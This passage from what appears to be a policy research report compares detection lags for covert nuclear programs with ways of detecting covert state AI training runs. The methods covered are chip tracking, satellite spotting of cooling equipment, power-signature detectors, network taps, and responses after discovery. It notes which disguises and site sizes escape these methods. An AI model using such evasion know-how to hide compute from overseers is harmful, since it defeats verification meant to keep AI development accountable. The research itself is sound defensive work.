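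The last number can't be taken literally, because most of the staff knew only their own part of the program, few could travel, and the Soviet Union punished traitors severely. In a more open country the rate could be thousands of times higher. We can't tell much about how long a secret will last from the number of people who know it unless we also know how hard it is for them to talk.

### How long the lags were

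The next table gives the time between the dates in years. The last two columns show how much the lag to confident identification changes if we choose the dates that make it shortest or longest.

| Program | To first suspicion | To confident identification | Shortest reading | Longest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| South Africa | 2 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| Iraq | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
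| Libya | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| North Korea | 2 | 13 | 2 | 14 |
| Biopreparat | 7 | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Syria | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Natanz | 2 | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| Fordow | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| **Median** | **3** | **6** | **3** | **13** |
| **Range** | **1–7** | **2–16** | **0–16** | **6–19** |

The median time to discovery doubles if it is measured to confident identification instead of first suspicion. The difference is largest for North Korea, because US officials suspected enrichment within about two years but nobody outside the country saw a plant for another eleven.

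The choice of dates within each case matters even more. The shortest estimates use a late start date and end at the first well-founded judgment, such as the American accusation against North Korea in 2002. The longest use an early start date and require much more certainty. For Dimona, the longest estimate runs from Israel's first secret feasibility work in 1955 to the late 1960s, when US agencies stopped treating the reprocessing question as open. For Natanz, it runs from the start of Iran's centrifuge research in 1985. An analyst could honestly report a median of either 3 or 13 years from the same nine programs, so these cases support the claim that discovery takes years, but not a precise figure.

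A government can point more satellites at a site, or ask for a visit, on suspicion alone. It will usually need something closer to proof to get other countries to punish a signatory. The timing condition therefore uses confident identification, so the median of six years is the more relevant figure.

Both figures are long compared with the 9 to 21 months that a large covert AI project might need for preparation and training. All nine programs went unidentified for longer than that, though Natanz exceeded it by only a few months.

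The National Academies nevertheless conclude that US intelligence learned of every known nuclear program "relatively early", whereas Cohen and Burr call the discovery of Dimona a "major blunder". These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the National Academies consider how much time was left before the bomb rather than how long the program had gone undetected. When the United States identified Dimona, its analysts expected the first plutonium one to four years later, so there was still time to act. Detection after three years is early if a program takes a decade, but far too late if it takes a year.

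### What is wrong with the sample

Among programs that have been found, the median lag to confident identification is 6 years. If there were three others, each still hidden after more than 16 years, the median would rise to 8.5 years. There may be no undiscovered programs on this scale, but small violations could more easily go unnoticed. South Korean scientists enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, and this became known four years later because their government reported it.

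Hidden stocks are even harder to find than hidden factories, because a state can leave them untouched in a warehouse. The National Academies thought that Russia could probably conceal material for several hundred weapons, because nobody knows exactly how much it made. They also note that, contrary to a common mistake, a state can't safely hide an amount equal to the full uncertainty in its stock. If inspectors know a state's stock of 100 tons to within 2 tons, the state can't safely hide 2 tons, but it has a 94% chance of getting away with hiding 0.4 tons. The same reasoning applies to chips that a state leaves out of its first declaration.

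The table is also biased in the opposite direction, because it consists mostly of famous surprises. The National Academies list six states that began work toward a nuclear weapon capability and then abandoned it: Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and Sweden. They say the United States had early indications of each program. Pakistan's secret enrichment plant at Kahuta was also discovered early. If we add the six abandoned programs and assume each was identified within two years, the median falls to three years. That assumption is generous, because an early indication may be only a suspicion.

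Governments may also have known sooner than they admit. The Americans appear to have had their own pictures of the Kalahari site before Brezhnev's letter but did not tell Britain, according to the History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*. Baker finds it convincing that US intelligence told the IAEA about Natanz before the Iranian opposition group that usually gets the credit exposed it in August 2002. Western governments watched Fordow for some time without saying so, and Iran declared the plant only after it learned that they knew. For the timing condition, private knowledge counts as discovery if the government that has it is willing to act. The true lags could therefore be somewhat shorter than the public record implies, especially for more recent cases, where many documents are still secret.

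Detection has also improved. Allison and Herzog argue that it improves in bursts, usually after a crisis: the discovery of Iraq's program led to broader inspection rights, and the exposure of Khan's network led agencies to combine trade and shipping data. The table seems to support this. The six programs that began before 2000 have a median lag of 8.5 years, compared with 3 years for the three that began later. But three cases is a very small sample, all three were in countries that Israel and the United States were watching closely, and a program that began in 2005 and is still secret would be missing from the list.

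The strongest objection to using these lags for an AI agreement is that most of the programs faced weak inspection rights or none. Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, South Africa joined only in 1991, and the biological weapons treaty had no inspectors. Iraq, Libya and North Korea had accepted inspections at some point, but Baker considers the rules they accepted very limited for undeclared sites. Since 1997, states have been able to sign an Additional Protocol, which makes it much easier for the IAEA to visit undeclared sites. Baker knows of no major failure under this stronger system.

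That record is encouraging, but it may reflect which states sign the protocol more than how well it works. States that plan to cheat have good reason to avoid the protocol, so it has had few serious tests. Even the stronger system depends on outside help. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA had investigated secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it began mainly because intelligence agencies had told it where to look, and in Iraq it had special powers granted after the Gulf War. Its ordinary procedures did not lead it to the site in any of the four states.

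The National Academies expected that a state which declared its facilities and accepted inspections on demand would be very unlikely to keep a complete bomb program secret "over time", but did not specify how long.

### The weapons that were not there

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies said with high confidence that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs. Most also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and sent a team, the Iraq Survey Group, to find the weapons. The group reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

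US intelligence agencies had relied heavily on two pieces of evidence. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, and they were right. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from a defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom US intelligence officers had not been able to question properly. He later admitted making it up.

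Defectors had also supplied the decisive evidence about Biopreparat and Iraq's calutrons. From a distance, Curveball looked like Pasechnik.

The agencies also remembered 1991, when they had missed a real Iraqi program by reading too little into the evidence, and many analysts now took the absence of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its work well. In 1959 their predecessors had rejected a largely correct report about Dimona because it contained a falsehood. An agency can reduce one kind of mistake by becoming more or less credulous, but it will make more of the other.

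A rough calculation shows why suspicion alone is poor evidence. Bayes' rule says how a new piece of evidence should change the odds that a state is cheating:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of this evidence if the state cheats}}{\text{chance of this evidence if it doesn't}}.$$

Suppose that one signatory in 20 is cheating (odds of 1 to 19), and that a certain kind of tip turns up for 80% of cheats and 10% of honest states. One tip multiplies the odds by eight, which raises the probability of cheating to about 30%. A second independent tip raises it to 77%, and a third to 96%. A government that wants to be 95% sure has to wait for all three, which explains part of the gap between first suspicion and confident identification.

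The calculation fails if the tips aren't independent. In 2002 analysts assumed Iraq had something to hide when they interpreted the tubes, the defector and Iraq's evasiveness, then treated each as confirming the others. By the rule above, the three should have counted as little more than one tip.

Inspectors supplied substantial independent evidence. They returned to Iraq in November 2002 with the right to go anywhere. On March 7, 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his staff had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program in three months of inspections.

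## What would expose covert training, and how early

No government has publicly caught a state in a covert frontier training run, and no inspectorate exists to look for one because no international agreement yet forbids it. Allison and Herzog count four clandestine nuclear efforts that came to light after 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, and use the count to estimate how often states try. AI has no such cases, so analysts have to infer how long discovery would take from the evidence a project would leave and from how well people can find data centers that nobody is hiding.

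The first evidence would probably be manufacturers' and sellers' records of the chips, which exist before the project has a building. Satellites can then photograph construction and cooling equipment, and electricity use rises when the chips start running. Insiders could talk at any time. A project with 100,000 H100s should leave several of these traces before training begins, but one with 1,000 might leave almost nothing for outsiders to notice except a gap in the chip records.

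### Chip production and sales

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored facility. The size of the cluster matters little to this method, because inspectors would track chips individually.

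Chips already in circulation are harder to trace. According to the figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, Epoch AI had identified the company that owned 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit rules out very little, since a million H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks.

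Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell you where it is. Epoch had found the facilities housing just 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it looked only for large facilities. Chips smuggled into China have false sales records or none.

Governments that could read the manufacturers' customer lists should do better. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, three times the initial size of Colossus. A reader's comment on *Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before an agreement. The project's researchers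 had different intuitions about covert projects and say they are still very uncertain.

Even so, chip records are probably the best place to start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, because the chip supply chain is narrow and the data centers may be hard to find. Spreading training over many small sites would make such a search even less reliable.

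Chips could eventually report their own location. A chip would answer coded messages from servers in known places, and since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Replies to several servers would narrow down its location. The method fails if someone can copy the chip's secret key, so Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before inspectors could rely on the method.

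### Construction and cooling equipment

Other governments can use satellites without the suspect's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls such methods "national technical means", a term from nuclear arms control. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that treaties from SALT I to New START authorized them and forbade the parties to interfere with them. An AI agreement could include the same rule. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures, but a state can close its airspace.

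An analyst can estimate a site's computing capacity, possibly before training begins, without learning who will use it or for what. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, visible cooling equipment, regulatory filings and information about chips to estimate that a Nebraska site has 237 megawatts of power for its computers and the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s. It labels its guess that Google DeepMind uses the chips "speculative".

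Cooling equipment is the most useful clue. A building with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor but gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, which usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 43% of US commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a building with only 100 has no distinctive outward sign.

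Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite surveillance reliably detects data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but is much less reliable below that. They admit that the direct evidence is thin. It comes from one test Joshua Clymer ran on a program for recognizing data centers. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

The four missed sites had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection starts to fail. A perfect score on the larger sites also doesn't rule out misses, because a program that finds all 30 sites in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 10%. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

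More importantly, nobody was trying to hide the data centers in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if a state was actively hiding them. They say that concealment needs more study and that the range of what is possible is very uncertain.

The next table compares what satellites can find with what a site of each size could train, assuming 40% utilization as before.

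| H100s | Approximate power | Satellite detection without concealment | Time to reach $10^{24}$ operations | Time to match GPT-4 | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Reliable | 7 hours | 6 days | 145 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly reliable | 3 days | 2 months | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unlikely | 29 days | 20 months | 40 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very unlikely | 10 months | 17 years | 400 years |

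(The power figures use Koopmanschap and Barten's round number of one kilowatt per H100. With everything else in the building, the total is closer to 1.3.)

Satellites are therefore much better suited to finding a project on the scale of Grok 4 than to enforcing the draft agreement's limit. A site too small for satellites to find could break the limit within a month but would need decades to match Grok 4 from scratch. Sites in the uncertain range matter more, because a concealed one with 50,000 H100s could match Grok 4 in less than ten months. The last two columns don't apply if a state starts from stolen weights.

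A site of a given size will also be able to hide more computing power over time. Epoch projects that the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, with 395 megawatts of power for its computers. At that efficiency, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, and would look the same from above.

Better algorithms have a similar effect. If their efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today will need 10,000 in about two years. Rahman assumes that efficiency would grow by 50% a year under an agreement, in which case the same reduction would take a little under six years. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of enforcement do.

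### Electricity and communications

A data center uses almost the same amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less when people go home. A utility's records could reveal this pattern once the chips were running. A request for a large new connection might raise questions earlier.

Many other sites use power in the same way as a covert training cluster, including ordinary data centers, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The US government has identified 137 domestic cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That averages 75 megawatts each, enough for more than 50,000 H100s. At one megawatt, a data center's load resembles that of a large hospital or a refrigerated warehouse, and at 0.1 megawatts it could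 belong to any of millions of businesses.

Power records also belong to utilities in the suspect state, which may not share them. They are most useful for checking buildings that have already attracted attention. If a country had a million candidate buildings and satellite analysis wrongly flagged one in 1,000, inspectors would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate. If power records ruled out 95% of those, the remaining 50 would be few enough to visit.

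Intercepted communications would probably reveal little about the training itself. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data inside the building, but the cluster's traffic with the outside world is modest. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate a size at which interception stops working, and they think a careful state could suppress this signal at a site of any size.

Agencies may learn more from what people say and buy. Scher suggests searching communications and financial records for signs of hiring and chip rentals, which could appear months before a training run. Britain uncovered Libya's centrifuge program similarly, by spying on the supplier. Once agencies suspect a particular building, they can place sensors nearby to detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions. The sensors can help confirm a suspicion, even about an underground site, but agencies can't use them to search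 a whole country.

### Insiders

An insider can explain what the chips are for, which satellite images and power records do not show. Insiders can also come forward before, during or after a training run. But a small project has few people who could report it, and the Biopreparat case shows that even a very large staff can keep a secret for years.

An agreement could make reporting covert training safer and more rewarding. Scher proposes anonymous reporting channels, asylum for informants and their families, and payments modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC offers informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Most of those informants didn't have to escape a hostile government, so the program's success may not carry over to a secret state project.

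Inspectors could also interview AI researchers. Scher roughly estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI, few enough that a verification body could interview many of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. It also lets any party request a short-notice inspection at any site in another party's territory, but no party has used that right.

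AI may change how useful insiders are for exposing covert training. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect, so a covert project could employ fewer people who might expose it. But *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make disinformation pervasive and electronic communications less secure, which would make human sources more important. Both could be true, in which case agencies would depend more on a smaller number of insiders.

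Some evidence would appear only after the training run. Researchers usually write down their ideas and experiments, so investigators who search a project's files could reconstruct what it did. Scher also suggests testing the models of known AI developers for gains in ability that their declared work can't explain. Neither method helps much against a state that keeps both the files and the finished model secret.

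### Monitoring a declared data center

At a declared data center, inspectors know where the chips are but need to find out what the chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate task from finding hidden clusters. It also distinguishes checking whether the declared work is permitted from checking whether the operator has declared all its work. Inspectors need to look for both false descriptions and omitted jobs, since an operator could cheat either way.

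Occasional visits are a poor way to detect covert training. A site with 100,000 H100s can pass the draft agreement's training compute limit in seven hours. The reasoning behind the IAEA's timeliness goals suggests that inspectors would have to visit at least that often, which would mean being there around the clock.

Another reason for continuous monitoring is that a training run uses up no chips. Uranium taken from a store is still missing at the next inspection, but after a covert training run the operator can return the machines to their normal work, and inspectors who count them a month later will find every one in place. The inspectors therefore need a record of how the chips were used between visits.

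If recording is continuous and the operator can't alter the records, inspectors could check them every day or two and still discover a run on the scale of Grok 4 long before it finished on 100,000 chips. They would need to check more often at larger sites, or if a short period of further training could make an existing model dangerous.

#### Watching the power

Training produces a regular pattern in power use that a meter can measure. The chips compute an update to the weights, exchange their results and repeat, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* presents a detector that looks for this pattern in readings from a meter outside the chips. In a series of tests, the operator claimed that a cluster was only running finished models for users but secretly trained on it as well.

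The detector caught most of the disguised runs within a day. Against the strongest disguise the researchers found, it still failed about one time in seven after a day. However, that disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same performance, so a 145-day run would take about 280 days.

In one day, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization do about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The detector would therefore usually identify the violation after the training run had passed the limit, but before it had used 1% of the computation used to train Grok 4. With 700,000 H100s, a run could do more operations in a day than GPT-4's training took.

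These results are more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart expected. They thought it would probably be difficult to classify a state's computing from its power use. But the tests could include only disguises the researchers had thought of. The study also concerns training that is hidden among other kinds of work and keeps all the chips working in step. If the site has permission to train one model, a rhythm in the power readings can't by itself show whether the operator is training a different one.

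#### Checking a sample of the work

Inspectors need information about the computation itself to tell one run from another. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. Before learning which parts the inspectors would check, the operator would commit to a record of everything the cluster did. A computer without outside connections would then repeat a random sample of the work and compare the results, so the inspectors wouldn't need to take away the operator's data.

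A small sample can be enough. Suppose a forbidden run takes up 1% of a cluster's work and the operator has falsified that part of the record. Each random check has a 1% chance of picking it, so the chance that $n$ checks all miss is

$$0.99^{n}.$$

If a covert run uses 1% of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s, 300 random checks have about a 5% chance of missing it. The run would need 29 days to reach $10^{24}$ operations, which leaves time to make the checks. This estimate holds only if a check always recognizes a falsified record and the network taps copy all the traffic.

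The second assumption is harder to meet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) develops a method for an operator to prove that a cluster ran only the work the operator had declared. It leaves others to decide whether that work was allowed. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists unsolved problems with copying the optical signals and with manufacturing taps that can handle enough data, and calls for demonstrations and pilot projects.

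#### Slowing the chips down

Inspectors would have more time if the chips could not exchange data so quickly. Scher and Thiergart consider dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones between groups. A group could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth. But in ordinary training, the groups would have to exchange updates to all the weights. For a model with 1.5 trillion weights at two bytes each, one exchange over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take nearly seven hours, and a training run requires many thousands of them.

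A group of 128 H100s working alone at 40% utilization would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{128 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 2.0 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 226 days, to reach the limit that the whole site could pass in seven hours. It would reach the lower limit for further training in about 23 days. This is the closest AI equivalent to the cap on Iran's centrifuges: it gives inspectors enough time to work at something like the nuclear pace. They would still have to make sure that nobody restored the fast connections, and researchers are looking for ways to train with less communication.

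#### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement: security features built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Ideally, each would be enough on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six. The methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. A state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers solve several open problems.

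Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still conclude that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware. Other agreements, including rules on what data centers may compute, would need new verification hardware in those data centers.

| Method | Readiness | Source of the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Now, if the state allows access | Scher and Thiergart |
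| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Soon, with uncertain effectiveness | Baker and colleagues |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Monitoring equipment for the data centers in Plan A | One to two years | Astral Codex Ten |
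| Verification of data-center rules | A few years, with serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Technical checks that withstand a determined state | After substantial further research | Baker and colleagues |

These are researchers' judgments, and a prototype that works in a laboratory may take much longer to install in hundreds of data centers. As a cruder fallback in the meantime, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have states bring their chips together in monitored facilities and switch off any whose use inspectors couldn't verify. Inspectors can already check whether a chip is off. Governments may be unwilling to do this, because the same chips run services people use every day.

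Of these methods, only whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work would reveal a hidden data center. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and found more focus on controlling known facilities than on finding hidden ones. They don't conclude that all researchers should switch to finding hidden sites, since progress there may be harder. But better monitoring of declared data centers gives a state that intends to cheat more reason to use an undeclared one, as good inspections do with nuclear facilities.

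### How the traces compare with nuclear ones

A large covert training run would be easier to notice from its power use than a centrifuge plant would be. The table lists the earlier figures for both technologies.

| Facility | Electricity or heat |
|---|---|
| Reactor that makes plutonium for ten bombs a year | 250 MW of heat |
| 100,000 H100s | 130 MW |
| 10,000 H100s | 13 MW |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.3 MW |
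| Centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for ten bombs a year | 0.3 MW |

A cluster like the first one at Colossus gives off about half as much heat as the reactor and uses more than 400 times as much power as the centrifuges. That makes a frontier training site more like North Korea's reactor than its enrichment plant. Satellites found that reactor early, though Syria managed to disguise one. The invented state's 1,000 chips use about four times as much power as the centrifuge plant, which is still too little to stand out.

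Enrichment plants and reactors tend to leave traces of radioactive material, which are the most distinctive nuclear evidence. Inspectors can wipe a surface, analyze the particles and often tell whether somebody handled uranium there and how enriched it was. They may be able to do this well after the work has ended. A training run leaves no such particles, and a room of chips that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that didn't. If the operator has erased the records, a late inspection may find nothing.

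The difficulty of making AI chips in secret partly makes up for this. A state can learn to make centrifuges in its own workshops, as Iran did, but Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Inspectors at a few known companies could therefore watch almost all new production. Their records would be most useful years into an agreement, when the chips that states had hidden at the start were wearing out and new ones were much faster.

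## From discovery to consequences

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", that a state considering cheating has more reason to fear the response than the discovery. Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé believed the arms control debate paid too much attention to finding violations. He thought even near-certain detection would not deter a state that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

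*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle 1960) lists what a caught violator might face: the disapproval of world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. Ikle expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He also doubted that restoration would deter anyone, since a cheater who is caught ends up no worse off than if there had been no agreement.

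A little algebra shows why. Suppose successful cheating is worth $G$, other states catch the cheater with probability $q$, and they then take away the gain and impose a further loss $L$. On average, cheating pays if

$$(1-q)\,G > q\,L.$$

If the others only restore the earlier situation, the penalty $L$ is zero and a state can expect to gain by cheating whenever it has any chance of escaping detection. With an 80% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed a quarter of the gain to deter cheating. If the response comes too late to take the gain away, the condition for cheating becomes $G > qL$, and the penalty has to exceed 1.25 times the gain, which is five times the penalty needed with a prompt response.

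The response lag, $R$, has four parts, which can overlap. The government that made the discovery has to confirm the evidence, persuade its allies or an international body, decide what to do, and do it. In the three nuclear cases below, this took between six months and more than four years, and persuading and deciding took the longest.

### Six months to destroy Syria's reactor

US intelligence had an incomplete picture of Syria's project for years. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), officials said that by 2003 they thought North Korean contacts with Syria were probably nuclear, and that in 2005 they learned which region to search. Satellite pictures then led them to the disguised building near the Euphrates but did not reveal its purpose.

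In early March 2007, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission and copied about three dozen photographs of the building's interior from his computer. In *The Silent Strike*, Makovsky (2012) reconstructed the next six months from interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials.

| Date in 2007 | Event | Days elapsed |
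|---|---|---|
| March 8 | The Mossad shows the evidence to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert | 0 |
| April 18 | Israel tells the US defense secretary | 41 |
| June 17 | President George W. Bush discusses the options with his advisers | 101 |
| July 13 | Bush tells Olmert that he prefers diplomacy | 127 |
| September 5 | Israel's security cabinet votes to attack | 181 |
| September 6 | Israeli aircraft destroy the reactor | 182 |

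Bush wanted certainty, because the false alarm over Iraq was still recent. The CIA matched the windows, doors and holes in the photographs to those in satellite pictures, and other agencies checked the photographs separately. CIA director Michael Hayden later described how analysts tested other explanations, including a conventional power plant, a water treatment plant, and a reactor that North Korea was building abroad for its own use. None fit the evidence as well. (Jeffrey Lewis, who reproduced the account in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), says he is inherently suspicious of such flattering stories from an agency about itself.)

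The agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor. They also believed it was part of a weapons program, but had only "low confidence" in that judgment because they had found no reprocessing plant and no work on a warhead. Bush concluded that he could not justify an attack. Israel had much the same evidence, but considered it sufficient and acted.

The accounts differ on what Bush offered instead. According to Makovsky, he wanted to send Syria an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor under the supervision of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In *Red Light, Green Light*, Doran, who worked in the Bush White House until that April, describes a plan to refer the case to the IAEA and the UN, and dates the call to early July. Either way, Olmert refused because he thought Syria would use the time to finish the reactor. Hayden feared that Syria, if warned, would put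 a day-care center in the building. Bush then promised not to obstruct Israel.

The Israeli cabinet argued for much of the summer, and Defense Minister Ehud Barak wanted more time to prepare for Syrian retaliation. After the cabinet voted, eight aircraft took off before midnight and had dropped their bombs by 12:53 a.m. Carrying out the decision took less than one of the 182 days, although the armed forces had been preparing during the debate.

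Israel could move this quickly because it needed nobody else's permission and regarded the reactor as a threat to its existence. It also faced a deadline, because bombing the reactor after Syria had loaded the fuel could have contaminated the Euphrates. US officials judged that from early August the reactor could start at any time, though it would probably need weeks or months of testing first.

The strike ended the project, and Syria didn't retaliate. Israel said nothing in public so that President Bashar al-Assad could deny that he had lost a reactor, and it officially confirmed the attack only in 2018. The Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* notes that the strike drew almost no international criticism, whereas Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 caused an outcry.

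International institutions took much longer to respond to the same violation. The IAEA's director general first told its board about the allegation on June 2, 2008, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). By then Syria had demolished and buried the remains, and it allowed inspectors only one visit. The agency concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. On June 9 the board voted 17 to 6 to report Syria to the Security Council, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. The Council imposed no penalty. If Israel had relied on this process, the reactor could have been running for more than three years before the vote.

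### Four years to sanction Iran over Natanz

An Iranian opposition group exposed the Natanz enrichment site on August 14, 2002. The Security Council adopted its first sanctions against Iran on December 23, 2006, 52 months later.

Inspectors took six months to reach the site, arriving in February 2003. They then had to establish whether Iran had broken a rule. Under the version of the safeguards rules that Iran had accepted, it had to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so an unfinished enrichment plant was not clearly a violation. The inspectors eventually found firmer grounds, including uranium that Iran had imported and used in secret, and the IAEA listed many breaches in November 2003.

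Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran, which agreed to suspend enrichment in October 2003 and, after disputes about what this covered, agreed again in November 2004. Governments that wanted to punish Iran had to wait while others sought a settlement. After Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005, the IAEA's board formally found it in noncompliance that September. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. In July, the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching, and it imposed sanctions when Iran did not.

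The negotiations arguably achieved more than the sanctions. Starting 14 months after the exposure, they kept most enrichment work suspended until January 2006. The sanctions banned countries from supplying Iran's enrichment and missile programs and froze the assets of people involved in them, but Iran kept building and within a year was running almost 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz.

### Fordow: watched first, exposed later

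Western governments identified the Fordow plant in early 2009 and kept quiet while they prepared a joint case. On September 21, Iran, which had apparently learned of this, sent the IAEA a brief letter about a new enrichment plant. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the discovery four days later.

Waiting let them collect better evidence and gave Iran less room to explain Fordow away, but it also meant that construction continued. The IAEA's board called on Iran in November 2009 to stop building, and the Security Council adopted further sanctions on June 9, 2010, about 16 months after the confident identification. Iran finished the plant anyway and had begun enriching uranium to 20% there by January 2012. It stopped in January 2014 under an interim deal, and the 2015 agreement barred enrichment at Fordow for 15 years. American aircraft bombed the site in June 2025.

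| Case | Confident identification | First penalty | Lag | Immediate effect on the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | March 2007 | Air strike, September 6, 2007 | 6 months | Destroyed |
| Natanz | August 2002 at the latest | UN sanctions, December 23, 2006 | 52 months | Continued after a negotiated pause |
| Fordow | Early 2009 | UN sanctions, June 9, 2010 | About 16 months | Completed |

Exposing Fordow also limited how Iran could use the plant, which the last column does not show. Iran had built it for a sneak-out, but after September 2009 inspectors visited regularly, so Iran could use it only for a breakout that they would notice. Exposing a hidden data center can have a similar effect if the state then lets inspectors in, but if it keeps them out, the training run continues.

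### Why persuasion takes so long

The Security Council can act quickly if the facts are plain. North Korea announced its first nuclear test on October 9, 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions on October 14, after five days. It had been considering Natanz for eight months at that point and needed two more. (Speed didn't make these sanctions effective either. North Korea tested again in 2009.)

Roberts gives two reasons why coalitions against a violator form slowly. First, governments may doubt the evidence, especially if the accuser has been wrong before. US allies remembered the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using toxins in Southeast Asia, and the Clinton administration's failure to convince critics that a Sudanese factory it had bombed was making weapons. Roberts adds that some governments find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to help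 punish a violator. Second, governments may not feel threatened. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

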